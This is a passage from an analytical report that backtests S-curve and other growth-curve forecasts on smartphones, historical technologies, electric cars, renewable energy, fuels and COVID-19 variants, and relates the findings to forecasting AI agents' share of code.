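The odds of owning a smartphone rose from 0.538 to 1.273 in the two years to May 2013, a factor of 2.36. July 2015 is 1.08 two-year periods after May 2013, so the logistic forecast for the odds is 1.273 × 2.36^1.08, or 3.21, which is a share of 76%. The table applies the other rules to the same readings. Its last two columns repeat the forecasts with Pew's July 2013 reading of 53%, taken two months after the 56% reading.

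| Rule | July 2015, from 56% | November 2016, from 56% | July 2015, from 53% | November 2016, from 53% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 93% | 127% | 78% | 101% |
| Straight line | 79% | 93% | 70% | 81% |
| Logistic | 76% | 85% | 69% | 78% |
| Gompertz | 74% | 81% | 67% | 75% |
| Mirror rule | 71% | 78% | 65% | 72% |
| No change | 56% | 56% | 53% | 53% |
| Measured | 68% | 77% | 68% | 77% |

All the forecasts were calculated for this report with a ceiling of 100%. The doubling forecast from the May reading was 25 percentage points too high in July 2015 and passed 100% that November. Assuming that nobody else would ever buy a smartphone gave a smaller error. The logistic forecast was 8 percentage points too high on both dates. The mirror rule, in which the same fraction of the remaining non-users switches every year, came closest.

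Starting from the July reading changes the ranking. Two Pew surveys that month both found 53%, and since few people were giving up their smartphones, most of the 3-point drop is probably sampling error. From 53%, the logistic misses by only a point on each date, while the mirror rule is about 3 and 5 points too low. So a small error in one reading mattered about as much as the choice among the S-curves, though the doubling forecast was still 24 points too high by November 2016.

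The measured share also depended on how ownership was defined. Pew Research Center's *Smartphone Ownership 2013* (2013) counted people as smartphone owners if they said either that their phone was a smartphone or that it ran on a common smartphone platform. Of cellphone owners, 55% said the first and 61% said at least one. Since 91% of adults owned a cellphone, the first question alone would have put smartphone ownership at about 50% of adults (own calculation) instead of 56%.

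The assumed ceiling of 100% was also wrong, or at least premature. Smartphone ownership reached 85% in 2021 and was 91% in 2024, 2025 and 2026, although Pew switched from telephone to web and mail surveys in 2023, which makes the later figures harder to compare with the earlier ones. The logistic forecast from May 2013 put ownership at 97% by early 2021. Even with a ceiling of 91%, a logistic forecast made in 2013 would have predicted 74% for July 2015 and 81% for November 2016, so the wrong ceiling explains at most half of the error (own calculations).

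### Telephones in 15 countries

A test on one product from two forecast origins can't show which curve forecasts best in general. Meade and Islam ran a much larger test in *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), using 17 growth curves and 25 series of telephone ownership from 15 countries. They fitted the curves to 20 years of each series and forecast the next 10 or 11 years, which they had held back. They measured the error in the units of the series and as a percentage, and recorded whether the fitting procedure settled on an answer and whether the estimated ceiling was plausible.

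The simple logistic, the Gompertz and the "local" logistic did significantly better than more elaborate models. The local logistic applies the growth rate to the latest reading instead of to the fitted curve, much as the GitHub forecasts in earlier sections do. The flexible logistic, or FLOG, was one of the models that did worse. Its extra parameters let the growth rate change over time, but they probably also let it fit errors in the data, as with the Bertalanffy–Richards curve.

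The paper's abstract compares the curves only with one another, not with a no-change or doubling forecast, so the ranking doesn't show how much more accurate the best curves were than these simple rules. Telephone ownership also changes slowly, and a 20-year history probably covers more of the curve than any series on AI-written code does.

Two years earlier, Peg Young had looked for a way to choose a growth curve before fitting any. Young tried nine curves on many technology series, grouped the series by the characteristics of their data, and looked for the curve that forecast each group best. Two or three early readings rarely show the characteristics needed to apply such a rule.

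Meade and Islam returned to the choice of model in *Technological Forecasting* (1998), where they sorted 29 models into three classes by when the inflection point comes. On simulated data, they found it easier to identify the right class than the best model within it. Picking one of several about equally plausible models throws information away, so they combined the forecasts. The combined forecast tended to be more accurate than the individual forecasts.

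For smartphones, averaging the logistic and Gompertz forecasts beats both curves when they start from the 53% reading, but not when they start from 56%. From 53%, the logistic is 1 point too high for July 2015 and the Gompertz 1 point too low, so their average is almost exactly right. For November 2016 the average is 76%, closer to the measured 77% than either curve. From 56%, both curves are too high on both dates, so the average is better than the logistic but worse than the Gompertz (own calculations). Averaging reduces errors that come from the shape of the curve, but it can't remove an error that all the curves share, such as one from a bad last reading or a wrong ceiling.

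### How 120 technologies were chosen

The largest backtest so far is in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, a working paper by Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026). They collected 1,362 historical series and kept 120, which range from canals and sewing machines to heart transplants and mobile phones. The detailed tables are in Wagenvoort's thesis.

| Reason for removal | Series removed | Series left |
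|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 readings | 404 | 958 |
| Never passed 80% of its estimated ceiling | 290 | 668 |
| Fewer than 5 readings below 35% of the ceiling | 211 | 457 |
| Duplicate, or not a technology | 302 | 155 |
| Implausible ceiling or poor data | 34 | 121 |
| Too similar to another series | 1 | 120 |

They also cut off the end of any series in which the technology declined, so the data cover the rise and the levelling off. Some of these decisions required judgement, but restoring the one near-duplicate series and those removed for implausible ceilings or poor data left the main results about the same.

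Only 42 of the 120 series are shares. They include the share of transatlantic passengers who flew, the share of gasoline that was unleaded, and all four household technologies, such as dishwashers and flush toilets. The other 78 are quantities, such as kilometres of railway track. Wagenvoort found no significant difference between the two groups in growth rates or in how well an S-curve fitted them. But the shares reached their inflection points sooner after the first reading, which suggests their records start later in the curve.

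The logistic, Gompertz and Bertalanffy–Richards curves all fitted the finished histories well, typically explaining more than 90% of the variation. Giving each technology its own β, the parameter that sets where the curve starts to slow, barely improved the fit.

The forecasts were a better guide to choosing β. Values of 1/3 and 1.5 did clearly worse than the chosen 2/3, while 1/2 and 1 (the logistic) were only slightly worse. Estimating a separate β for each technology gave point forecasts of similar accuracy but less reliable ranges. The evidence for an asymmetric curve over a logistic is therefore modest. Tankwa, Vazquez Bassat and colleagues (2025), in *Technological progress at national level*, analysed 27 datasets on national adoption and chose the logistic because it is robust and has few parameters.

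### Errors at each stage of the curve

For the backtest, Wagenvoort fitted the data up to the point where a technology had reached 5% of its eventual ceiling, forecast the rest, and then repeated this from 10%, 25% and 50%. Each fit needed at least five readings, so the test covered 68 technologies when starting from 5% and all 120 when starting from 50%.

The Bayesian method started from a broad guess about each curve's ceiling, speed and timing, then updated the guess using the data. Wagenvoort took the middle of the resulting range as the forecast and measured errors on a logarithmic scale. The table converts the errors to factors, so 2 means the forecast was half or double the outcome. The no-change column is this report's own calculation. A forecast that stays at 5% is too low by a factor of 10 once the technology reaches 50%.

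| Stage reached, as % of ceiling | No change from 5% | Bertalanffy–Richards (β = 2/3) | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 14 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 20 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

These are median errors, so half of the technologies did worse. They are larger than the working paper's summary implies. It describes forecasts as typically accurate to within a factor of two, even from a 5% origin and decades ahead. The thesis makes the same claim, describing the errors as typically below 100%. The discrepancy may come from reading a logarithmic error of 1 as 100%, when it is a factor of 2.7. When the errors are grouped by years ahead instead of by stage, the Bertalanffy–Richards forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.0 to 2.5 for most of the first 30 years. The working paper came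 after the thesis and has a different solar forecast, so its backtest may also have changed slightly.

Forecasts from later origins had smaller errors, as expected. The next table gives the average logarithmic error over all later stages, converted to a factor.

| Forecast origin | No change | Bertalanffy–Richards (β = 2/3) | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.6 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
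| 10% | 4.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Wagenvoort did not compare the curves with a no-change forecast. In that comparison (own calculation), all three curves were far better than assuming no change for forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling. At 50%, the logistic was no better, and the Bertalanffy–Richards curve was only slightly better. The calculation slightly understates the no-change errors, because the last reading before each forecast is usually a little below 5% or 50%.

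The Gompertz curve had the smallest average error from the 10% origin onwards, but Wagenvoort rejected it. Its forecasts from the 5% origin were typically about half of the outcome, and Wagenvoort argues that this low bias by chance cancelled some of the upward errors caused by noise. That is a good reason to distrust the curve at early origins, but a weaker one at 25% and 50%, where its bias was at most slightly larger than that of the Bertalanffy–Richards curve. GitHub's 40% lies between those two origins if its ceiling is 100%.

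Wagenvoort also tried the Bass model, whose forecasts were much too low. But the starting guesses had been tuned for the other curves, and Wagenvoort draws no strong conclusion from the result.

### When the ceiling is known

The backtest did not use the fact that a share can't pass 100%. Its starting guess about the ceiling was the same for all 120 technologies and peaked at 36 times the latest reading, which would be 180% for a share at 5%. Fitting the readings makes the estimate more sensible, but the Bertalanffy–Richards forecasts from the 50% origin were still typically about 35% too high.

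Errors from the 5% origin fell substantially when Wagenvoort narrowed the starting guess for the ceiling according to how far along its curve a technology appeared to be. This suggests that the Gompertz curve may have done well because it slows early, which partly makes up for a ceiling that is too high. That advantage could disappear once the ceiling is fixed at 100%.

In another test, Wagenvoort fixed the ceiling of each technology's Bertalanffy–Richards curve at the value estimated from its full history, fitted only the speed and date to early data, and compared the forecast date of each milestone with the real one.

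| Data used | Technologies | 25% of ceiling | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.5% of the ceiling | 56 | 4.7 years late | 7.9 years late | 12.0 years late | 12.1 years late |
| Up to 10% of the ceiling | 86 | 1.1 years late | 1.6 years late | 3.3 years late | 6.0 years late |

The table gives signed median errors, so early and late misses partly cancel and the typical miss was larger. In every cell the median forecast was too late, probably in part because growth rates estimated from early data were too low. In the main backtest, the rate estimated at the 5% origin was typically about three-quarters of the rate estimated from the full history. Fixing the ceiling of an AI share at 100% removes one source of error, but the forecast date could still be several years too late.

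### A factor of two on a share

A forecast within a factor of two is useful for solar capacity in 2050, but it often gives very little information about a share. If the forecast share is 45%, a factor of two either way gives a range from 22.5% to 90%, and the odds at the two ends differ by a factor of 31. If it is 60%, the upper end is 120%, which is impossible for a share.

A doubling forecast is no better over the long run, but the comparison is less one-sided than it might seem. Wagenvoort's tables for the 120 technologies don't include one. Suppose, though, that a share follows a logistic curve exactly and the forecaster knows precisely how fast its odds grow. A doubling forecast made at 5% is then too high by a factor of

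0.95 / (1 − share)

This gives 1.9 when the share has reached 50%, 3.2 at 70% and 9.5 at 90% (own calculations). The fitted curves in the backtest did worse than 1.9 at the halfway stage, typically missing by 2.8 to 3.4. That doesn't make doubling the better method, because a real doubling forecast would have had growth-rate errors too. But up to about the halfway point, an error in the growth rate can cause as large a miss as ignoring the limit. Beyond 70%, ignoring the limit is the main source of error, and measuring the growth rate better can't make the doubling forecast accurate.

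The tests also measure progress against the final ceiling, which a forecaster couldn't have known at the time. Wagenvoort placed each origin at 5% or 10% of that ceiling. An observed share of 5% could be 5% of the way to 100% or half of the way to 10%. The errors in the tables include some of that uncertainty, because the method had to estimate the ceiling, but a forecaster couldn't have known which row of the table applied.

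### Did the ranges hold the outcomes?

Forecast ranges are well calibrated if, for example, 90% ranges contain the outcome 90% of the time. Wagenvoort checked where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution. The measure of misfit is the largest gap between the share of outcomes that should have fallen below some level and the share that did. A gap of 30 percentage points could mean that 40% of outcomes fell below a level that 70% should have fallen below.

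Technologies often grew past the top of the original ranges, so Wagenvoort widened the ranges, the upper half more than the lower. The amount of widening depended on the forecast origin. The table gives the largest gap in percentage points.

| Forecast origin | Bertalanffy–Richards, original | Bertalanffy–Richards, widened | Logistic, widened | Gompertz, widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 14 | 10 | 38 |
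| 10% | 22 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| 25% | 22 | 14 | 12 | 20 |
| 50% | 17 | 12 | 14 | 14 |

Widening improved the Bertalanffy–Richards and logistic ranges. From the first three origins, the widened logistic ranges were slightly better calibrated than the Bertalanffy–Richards ones, but they needed more widening, and the amount needed from the 5% origin changed when Wagenvoort restored the discarded series. Widening also cut the Gompertz gap from 60 points to 38 at the 5% origin, but the Gompertz ranges were still the worst calibrated from the first three origins. Widening doesn't move the middle of a range, and the Gompertz middle was too low.

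The amounts of widening came from the same 120 technologies used in the test, which could have made the results look too good. Wagenvoort checked this by calculating the widening for each technology from the other 119, and the gaps changed by less than a point. The value of β and the broad starting guesses also came from all 120 histories, which this check doesn't account for.

Forecast ranges for artificial series generated from the Bertalanffy–Richards curve needed hardly any widening. The ranges for real technologies must therefore be too narrow mainly because those technologies depart from the curve, and a longer series of clean readings might not fix that.

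Ranges were also too narrow when Wagenvoort supplied the ceiling. With data up to 10% of the ceiling, the 90% range for the date of reaching the halfway point contained the real date for only 45% of technologies, and for 76% after widening. The 68% range contained it for 33%, and for 55% after widening. These results suggest that even the widened range would be too narrow for a forecaster who knows the ceiling is 100%.

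### Technologies that finished their curve

All 120 technologies were selected from those that had already slowed down and come close to a ceiling. The historical sources also tend to record successful technologies. Wagenvoort says that the results hold only for technologies whose growth follows an S-curve, which the method assumes and the backtest could not confirm.

Testing a forecast only on products that succeeded can make it look much more accurate than it is. In an invented example, ten products each have a share of 5%, and their odds are growing equally fast. Six continue towards 100%, while four stall at 10%. A logistic forecast with a ceiling of 100% predicts that all ten will reach 50% on the same date. That is exactly right for the six, so a test on them alone would find no error. But the average share across all ten on that date is 34%, and the forecast is five times too high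 for the four that stalled.

Wagenvoort's data could include stalled products, because a curve that levels off at 10% is still complete if the record is long enough. But people rarely compile long records of such products. Fisher and Pry's list of 17 substitutions has the same weakness, since it contains no product that stalled after a promising start.

The rule that removed 290 series for not having reached 80% of their estimated ceiling also excludes technologies that are still growing fast, such as solar power. An S-curve fitted early would be most likely to predict the slowdown too soon for these technologies, as happened with Wagenvoort's simulated ceilings. So the backtest probably understates how often a technology stops short, and may also understate how often one keeps growing for longer than a fitted curve predicts. The two omissions don't cancel out, because they affect different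 forecasts.

The first omission seems more important for forecasting the share of work that AI does. Fixing the ceiling at 100% avoids fitting a ceiling that is too low, but it assumes that AI will eventually do all of the work. A collection of completed substitutions can't show how likely that is.

### Forecasting the side that shrinks

If AI's share of some kind of work rises, the share that people do falls, so forecasting the human share directly is a reasonable alternative. Wagenvoort's data are little help with this because they leave out periods of decline. MacRae (2018) assembled 25 records of declining technologies for *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, a thesis from Massey University in New Zealand, and found that such records are rarer than records of growth.

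The thesis compared three approaches on these series. The first fitted four curves: the logistic, the Gompertz, the Bass and the log-logistic. The second put all 25 series on a common scale and used their average path as the forecast. In the third, an online panel of 250 British managers with forecasting experience predicted 12 of the series. Some managers saw the past data as a table and others saw it as a graph.

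The logistic and Bass were consistently the best curves. The average path did about as well as those two, so a forecaster could get a respectable answer without fitting a curve. The managers' estimates were also competitive when MacRae pooled them. Managers who saw tables did better than those who saw graphs, and better than any of the fitted curves.

A straight line through the last three readings matched or beat all three approaches over short horizons. MacRae also compared the fitted curves with a benchmark that assumes no change, and the curves beat it in a small proportion of cases. None of the other studies described here reports such a benchmark, so their curves may have beaten their rivals without beating a very simple rule by much.

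The straight line can't be right for long, since it eventually takes a declining share below zero. Starting from the May 2013 smartphone reading, it gives the share of adults without a smartphone as 21% in July 2015 and 7% in November 2016, when the real figures were 32% and 23%. Starting from the July 2013 reading, it gives 30% and 19%, which is much closer (own calculations). These lines use two readings instead of MacRae's three, and a third would have reduced the influence of a bad last reading.

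The choice of error measure also affects a forecast's apparent accuracy more when the series is shrinking. MacRae used several measures, and the best method sometimes differed between them. Percentage errors grow as a series approaches zero, so a method can look poor because of a few data points at the end of the decline.

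## Tests on electric cars, fuels and virus variants

A logistic forecast made at a low share depends almost entirely on the early growth rate, because the ceiling is too far away to matter. The 120 finished technologies show how large the errors of such forecasts usually are, but they tell us little about when an early growth rate lasts. Electric cars, energy sources and COVID-19 variants are more useful for that, because we often know what changed while they were spreading.

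### Electric cars

Cumulative worldwide sales of electric cars since 2010 rose from about 6,500 at the end of 2010 to about 82 million at the end of 2025. A preprint posted in June 2026 backtested ten growth curves on these figures. It fitted the curves to the data for 2010 to 2014, forecast every year up to 2025, then moved the forecast origin forward a year and repeated the process.

The preprint forecast the stock of cars as cumulative sales, ignoring scrapped cars. It fixed the ceiling of every curve at 2 billion cars, or 45 million in a separate test on Germany, so the forecast stock as a share of its ceiling can't pass 100%. By the end of 2025 the stock had reached about 4% of the assumed ceiling worldwide and about 10% in Germany. The table gives forecasts of the 2025 stock, in millions of cars.

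| Data up to the end of | World, logistic | World, Gompertz | World, Weibull | Germany, logistic | Germany, Gompertz | Germany, Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 905 | 79 | 16 | 26.1 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 2017 | 191 | 55 | 32 | 8.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 2019 | 109 | 53 | 41 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 2020 | 84 | 50 | 42 | 11.7 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| 2021 | 93 | 60 | 57 | 14.5 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 2023 | 99 | 81 | 84 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
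| Actual 2025 stock | 82 | 82 | 82 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

From the 2014 origin, the logistic forecast for the world was 11 times too high and the Bass forecast was about 6 times too high. The Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long parts last, was 5 times too low, and four similar curves did about as badly. The Gompertz forecast was only 4% too low.

The change in the growth rate explains the ranking. The stock grew by an average of 88% a year from 2010 to 2025, but by only 36% in 2025 (own calculations). Saturation can't explain the drop, since on a logistic curve a stock at 4% of its ceiling still grows at 96% of its initial rate. Growth slowed for other reasons, and a logistic curve with a distant ceiling can't reproduce that slowdown. A Gompertz curve slows from the start, and one drawn through the 2010 and 2025 stocks also grows by 36% in its last year (own calculation).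 A Weibull curve at first rises as a power of time, which from 2014 implied a much sharper slowdown than the real one.

The near-perfect Gompertz forecast from 2014 was probably lucky, because the curve's forecasts got worse as data accumulated. From the 2020 origin, only five years ahead, it gave 50 million, which was 39% too low, while the logistic gave 84 million, which was almost exactly right. Averaged over all origins and all later years, the Gompertz forecasts for the world missed by 16%. That is a good result, but the origins share most of their data and the world is only one test case. The errors hardly changed when the preprint repeated the test with a ceiling of 3 billion cars.

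In Germany, more data made the forecasts worse. At the end of 2019, the logistic forecast for 2025 was 4.7 million electric cars, close to the actual total of 4.4 million. Government subsidies then pushed up sales from 2020 to 2022, and by the end of 2021 the forecast had tripled to 14.5 million. The government later reduced the subsidy and suddenly ended it in December 2023, and sales fell. Sales during the boom were a poor guide to sales without the subsidy.

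Forecasts published in advance also did badly. In 2020, Rietmann, Hügler and Lieven fitted logistic curves to electric car sales in 26 countries up to 2018, and their forecasts for 2025 were more than two-thirds too high. Srinivasan forecast only two years ahead, using sales up to 2023. A standard statistical model gave 103 million electric cars sold in 2025 and a neural network gave 7 million, but actual sales were 21.6 million.

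### Solar panels and heat pumps in Swiss towns

Zielonka, Wen and Trutnevyte (2023), in *Probabilistic projections of granular energy technology diffusion at subnational level*, tested S-curves on solar panels, heat pumps and battery electric cars in all 2,148 Swiss municipalities. This gave them thousands of growth histories for each technology, where national data would have given one. One of their three measures for each technology was the share of a municipality's solar potential in use, of its buildings with a heat pump, or of its cars that were electric. The results were similar for all three measures.

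The solar data began in 2000, the heat-pump data in 2001 and the car data in 2015, and all ended in 2021. The researchers fitted the curves to the early years, forecast the rest, then added a year to the fitted data and repeated the test. They forecast up to ten years ahead for solar panels and heat pumps but only four for cars. They tried six ordinary S-curves and six double ones, which add two S-curves so that growth can slow and then speed up again.

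For each town and curve, they compared two forecasts. The first extended the curve fitted to the town's own data. The second took the curves fitted to the roughly 30% of towns with the most similar histories and rescaled them to start from the town's latest reading. The median of those curves was the forecast, and their spread gave the range.

The median was more accurate for every curve and every technology. Curves fitted to a single town tended to level off too low, as they did in Wagenvoort's simulations. One slow year can make a town's curve bend too soon, but it has much less effect on a median over several hundred towns. If anything, the comparison favored the single-town fits, because the researchers left out the worst 2% of those fits' errors.

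The Bertalanffy curve and two versions of the Richards curve had smaller errors on average than the logistic, Gompertz and Bass curves. This Bertalanffy curve has its inflection point at 30% of the ceiling (own calculation), so its growth starts to slow even earlier than a Gompertz curve's. It then keeps growing for a long time, which may have offset the fits' tendency to level off too low. But its forecast ranges were often too narrow, and in some towns the logistic, Gompertz or Bass curve did well enough to get more than half of the weight in the combined forecast.

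For heat pumps and cars, the double curves mostly did worse than the ordinary ones, although they should have been good at following policy changes. Some of their ranges were also too wide to be useful. This is probably because their extra parameters are as hard to estimate from a short series as β is.

Zielonka and Trutnevyte (2025), in *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*, extended the test to eight technologies, 39 countries and 72 variants of the method. No variant was best everywhere, and the logistic variants were worst on average. A combination that gave more weight to variants with a good record beat every individual variant in tests on 2017 to 2022. Solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars still tended to grow faster than the combination's central forecast, and biogas more slowly.

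### Wind and solar power grow in pulses

The logistic forecast was far too high for electric cars and far too low for solar power. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) used data up to 2015 to forecast wind and solar power's shares of the world's electricity in 2023.

| Method | Onshore wind, 2023 | Solar, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (doubling) | 13% | 12% |
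| Logistic | 5% | 1.5% |
| Their own model | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual | 7% | 5.3% |

The doubling forecasts, which ignore the limit, were too high by a factor of 1.9 for wind and 2.3 for solar. The logistic forecasts were too low by a factor of 1.4 for wind and 3.5 for solar, so they did worse than the doubling forecasts for solar (own calculations).

The logistic probably errs in opposite directions because of how the ceiling was set. The electric-car test fixed it at 2 billion, far above the data, so it barely slowed a forecast whose early growth rate was too fast. Jakhmola and colleagues let the data determine the ceiling, and an early fit tends to put it too low. A logistic forecast of an AI share with its ceiling fixed at 100% is more like the electric-car test, and its main risk is that the growth rate falls.

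Jakhmola and colleagues also explain why a single S-curve fits wind and solar power badly. In each country, wind or solar power first grows slowly and erratically. Growth becomes consistent once the technology supplies about 1% of electricity (the median across countries), then speeds up as costs fall and political support builds. Eventually sites run short, local opposition grows or the grid can't take more, and annual additions peak. An S-curve has only one such peak, its inflection point, and growth slows permanently after it. In many countries, though, growth took off again after the government changed a subsidy, a market rule or a planning law. In Greece, Australia and China, a later pulse of wind or solar growth was faster than the first.

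A forecaster who fits a logistic curve just after the first peak in growth will mistake a pause for the end of growth, while one who fits it before the peak may miss the coming slowdown. Several pulses of growth in a row can add up to a fairly steady rise in percentage points, closer to a straight line than to the middle of an S-curve.

The PROLONG model uses the countries that adopted a technology early to forecast the world total. It discards each country's erratic early phase and measures how fast growth speeds up and where it peaks. It then compares these patterns with 13,000 simulated worlds of 150 countries each, in which some countries have one growth pulse and others two. Across wind, solar, nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones, its forecasts were more accurate than those made by extending a single curve. The researchers kept whichever version of the model did best on each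 technology's history, which may overstate its accuracy. They also warn that it can't anticipate abrupt changes, such as those after a geopolitical crisis, and that forecasts built from lists of planned projects are usually more accurate for periods of less than five years.

### Coal, gas and nuclear power

For most of a century, the shares of the world's fuels changed much more regularly. Marchetti's *Primary Energy Substitution Models* (1975) used only data from the 1930s to forecast oil's share of American energy up to 1970, and the forecasts were within about 1% of the recorded figures. He concluded that an energy source's future seemed "completely predetermined in the first childhood".

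In a later, harder test, Marchetti and Nakicenovic fitted their model, in which several fuels compete, to world data from 1900 to 1920 and forecast the next 50 years, which included a depression and a world war. The forecasts stayed close to the actual figures, except for natural gas, which was about 7 percentage points off by the end. Gas had only 2% of the market in 1920, so its growth rate was hard to measure.

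Given this record, they forecast that coal would be phased out fairly rapidly, that natural gas would play a dominant role over the next 50 years, and that solar power and nuclear fusion would supply almost nothing in that time. They considered the history of nuclear power too short to give a growth rate, so they assumed that it would supply 6% of the world's energy in 2000, with 10% as a faster case. They expected oil to have virtually disappeared in West Germany by 2000.

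The forecast for solar power has held up fairly well, since solar panels supplied 5.3% of the world's electricity in 2023 and electricity is only part of energy use. The assumption about nuclear power was also close for 2000, when its share was around 6 or 7%. But if the odds had kept growing at the assumed pace, nuclear power would have supplied about a quarter of the world's energy by 2025 (own calculation). Its share has shrunk instead. The Canadian energy scholar Vaclav Smil has observed that nuclear and hydroelectric power made up more of the energy mix in 2000 than they did later, largely because China's economic boom increased the use of coal, according to the Center for Jobs profile *Meet Vaclav Smil*. Oil was still Germany's largest source of energy in 2000.

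Gas grew far more slowly than forecast. Its share of fossil energy passed 25% only just before 2000, according to *Vaclav Smil on why there will be no energy transition*, an Energy Skeptic blog post that draws on Smil's work.

Smil argued in 2000 that Marchetti had been wrong. In 2008, Devezas and colleagues reported that the old pattern had broken and that fuel shares had been fairly flat since the mid-1980s. The first deviations date from the mid-1960s, before Marchetti and Nakicenovic published their forecasts, but supporters of the logistic model had expected the shares to return to their old lines. The fuel backtest covered 50 years in which growth rates happened to be stable. This was good evidence that growth rates could stay stable through wars and price shocks, but weak evidence that they would do so for the next 50 years.

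Marchetti and Nakicenovic had argued that neither politics nor prices had changed the rates of substitution in the past. Nuclear power became a counterexample after accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 turned many governments and voters against new reactors. Fisher and Pry had warned that a substitution may stop short of 100% where part of a market is "locked", a possibility that their assumption of a complete takeover tends to obscure.

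Later forecasters repeated the mistake about nuclear power. International Futures' *Energy Forecasts* describes a logistic diffusion model that Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka fitted to world energy data in 1996. Even after they made nuclear power less competitive in the model, it projected shares of about 30% each for nuclear, oil and gas by 2050, and about 5% for coal.

Smil (2006), in *Energy at the Crossroads*, dismisses long-range energy forecasts, whatever the method. His clearest example is a 1974 forecast by the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, which expected 1,200 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity in 2000. The country had 81.5 gigawatts, less than 7% of the forecast. But Smil also extrapolates from the past when he claims that new energy sources always need many decades to matter. He supported this claim partly by noting that solar panel materials were getting more expensive, and 17 years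 later solar power had passed 5% of the world's electricity.

### Virus variants

The logistic has done best on the shares of competing COVID-19 variants. Laboratories identify variants by genetically sequencing samples from infected people, so a variant's share is its fraction of the sequences collected in a given week.

Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024), in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, tested forecasts for eight countries in 2022. They made forecasts as of the 1st and 15th of every month, using only the sequences that laboratories had submitted by then. Because samples take weeks to process, even a variant's share on the forecast date is partly a forecast. Their baseline was a no-change forecast equal to the average of the last seven days with data.

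In their simplest model, the ratio between any two variants' shares changes by a constant factor each day. With two variants, this is the ordinary logistic model. The table gives the model's mean error in percentage points, with the error of a no-change forecast in brackets.

| Country | 30 days before the forecast date | On the forecast date | 30 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.4 (1.3) | 2.3 (5.1) | 6.3 (13.1) |
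| United Kingdom | 0.4 (1.5) | 2.2 (5.7) | 5.8 (13.9) |
| Japan | 1.4 (2.9) | 2.1 (10.1) | 7.3 (17.5) |
| South Africa | 2.5 (5.5) | 4.3 (13.2) | 7.0 (21.4) |
| Vietnam | 4.0 (21.0) | 8.6 (25.6) | 11.6 (33.2) |

The model's 30-day forecasts had a third to a half as much error as forecasts that assumed no change. This is stronger support than most of the earlier tests gave, because few of them included such a baseline.

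The average errors tend to understate the error for the leading variant, because Abousamra and colleagues averaged over all variants in circulation, including those close to 0%, which are easy to forecast. If seven variants are circulating and the forecast is 20 points too high for one, 20 points too low for another and exact for the rest, the average error is 5.7 points (own calculation). Most forecasts were very accurate and a few were far off. For the United States, the median error 30 days ahead was 0.7 points and the mean was 6.3.

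Many of the large errors came from new variants. The estimate of a variant's growth advantage changed sharply in the first one to three weeks after it appeared and then settled. Collecting more sequences helped only up to a point. When the researchers discarded part of the British and Danish data, about 1,000 sequences a week were enough for a 30-day forecast.

The 95% ranges were far too narrow, and in the countries with the most sequences they contained the real share less than half the time. More sequences narrow the range but don't reduce the chance that a variant's advantage will change. Abousamra and colleagues suspect that this contributes to the problem, as do sequence counts that vary more than random sampling would predict. A model that let the advantage drift over time had better ranges, but its central forecasts were about as accurate as those of the other models. A range for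 GitHub based only on sampling error would also be too narrow.

None of these models can forecast a variant that doesn't exist yet. An invented example shows how wrong a forecast can be when a new variant appears. Variant A has 90% of infections, B has 9% and C has 1%. Each week, B doubles relative to A and C quadruples.

| Week | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
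| 3 | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| 4 | 18% | 29% | 52% |
| 6 | 2% | 12% | 86% |

B's share peaks at around 32% and then falls, even though its advantage over A never changes. A logistic curve fitted to B's share in weeks 0 and 1, with everything else treated as one rival, predicts a share of 84% in week 6, when B's share is 12% (own calculations). Autocomplete's share could fall in the same way as agents spread.

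### How long an advantage lasts

The log-odds of a share rise at the difference between two growth rates. *Frequency dynamics predict viral fitness, antigenic relationships and epidemic growth* extends this to a difference that varies over time, adding up its value at each moment to get the total change in log-odds. A forecaster can therefore use different rates for different periods. If the log-odds of the agents' share on GitHub kept rising at the recent 0.197 a month until March 2027 and at half that rate afterwards, the share would reach 80% in September 2027, compared with 87.6% at a constant rate (own calculation).

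The hard part is predicting when the advantage will change. Sometimes the spread itself changes it. *SARS-CoV-2 evolution on a dynamic immune landscape* models a variant's advantage as depending on how many people it can still infect compared with its rivals, so the advantage shrinks as people catch the variant and become immune to it. The advantage of AI agents may shrink in a similar way if they take the easiest programming work first.

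Other causes are external, such as changes in policy. Electric car sales in Germany rose and then fell as the subsidy changed the price, and policy changes restarted wind and solar growth in countries where it had seemed to be ending. Price shocks don't always have an effect, as Marchetti and Nakicenovic pointed out about the 1973 oil crisis, and oil's share of American energy followed its early course for some 30 years. But replacing a power station or a fleet of cars takes decades, so fuel shares can't respond quickly to prices. A programmer can switch to another tool in an afternoon, so an advantage in software may not last as long.

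Data from other places helped in several of these tests. Data from Swiss towns with similar histories gave a better forecast than a town's own curve, and data from countries that adopted wind and solar power early improved the global forecast. Abousamra and colleagues also tried a model that assumed a variant's advantage was similar across countries. It matched or beat the separate national models everywhere, and it helped most in countries with few sequences, such as Vietnam and Trinidad and Tobago. Forecasts of the share of code written by AI could similarly use data from companies that gave their programmers agents a year earlier than others, if those companies published their figures and counted the code in the same way.

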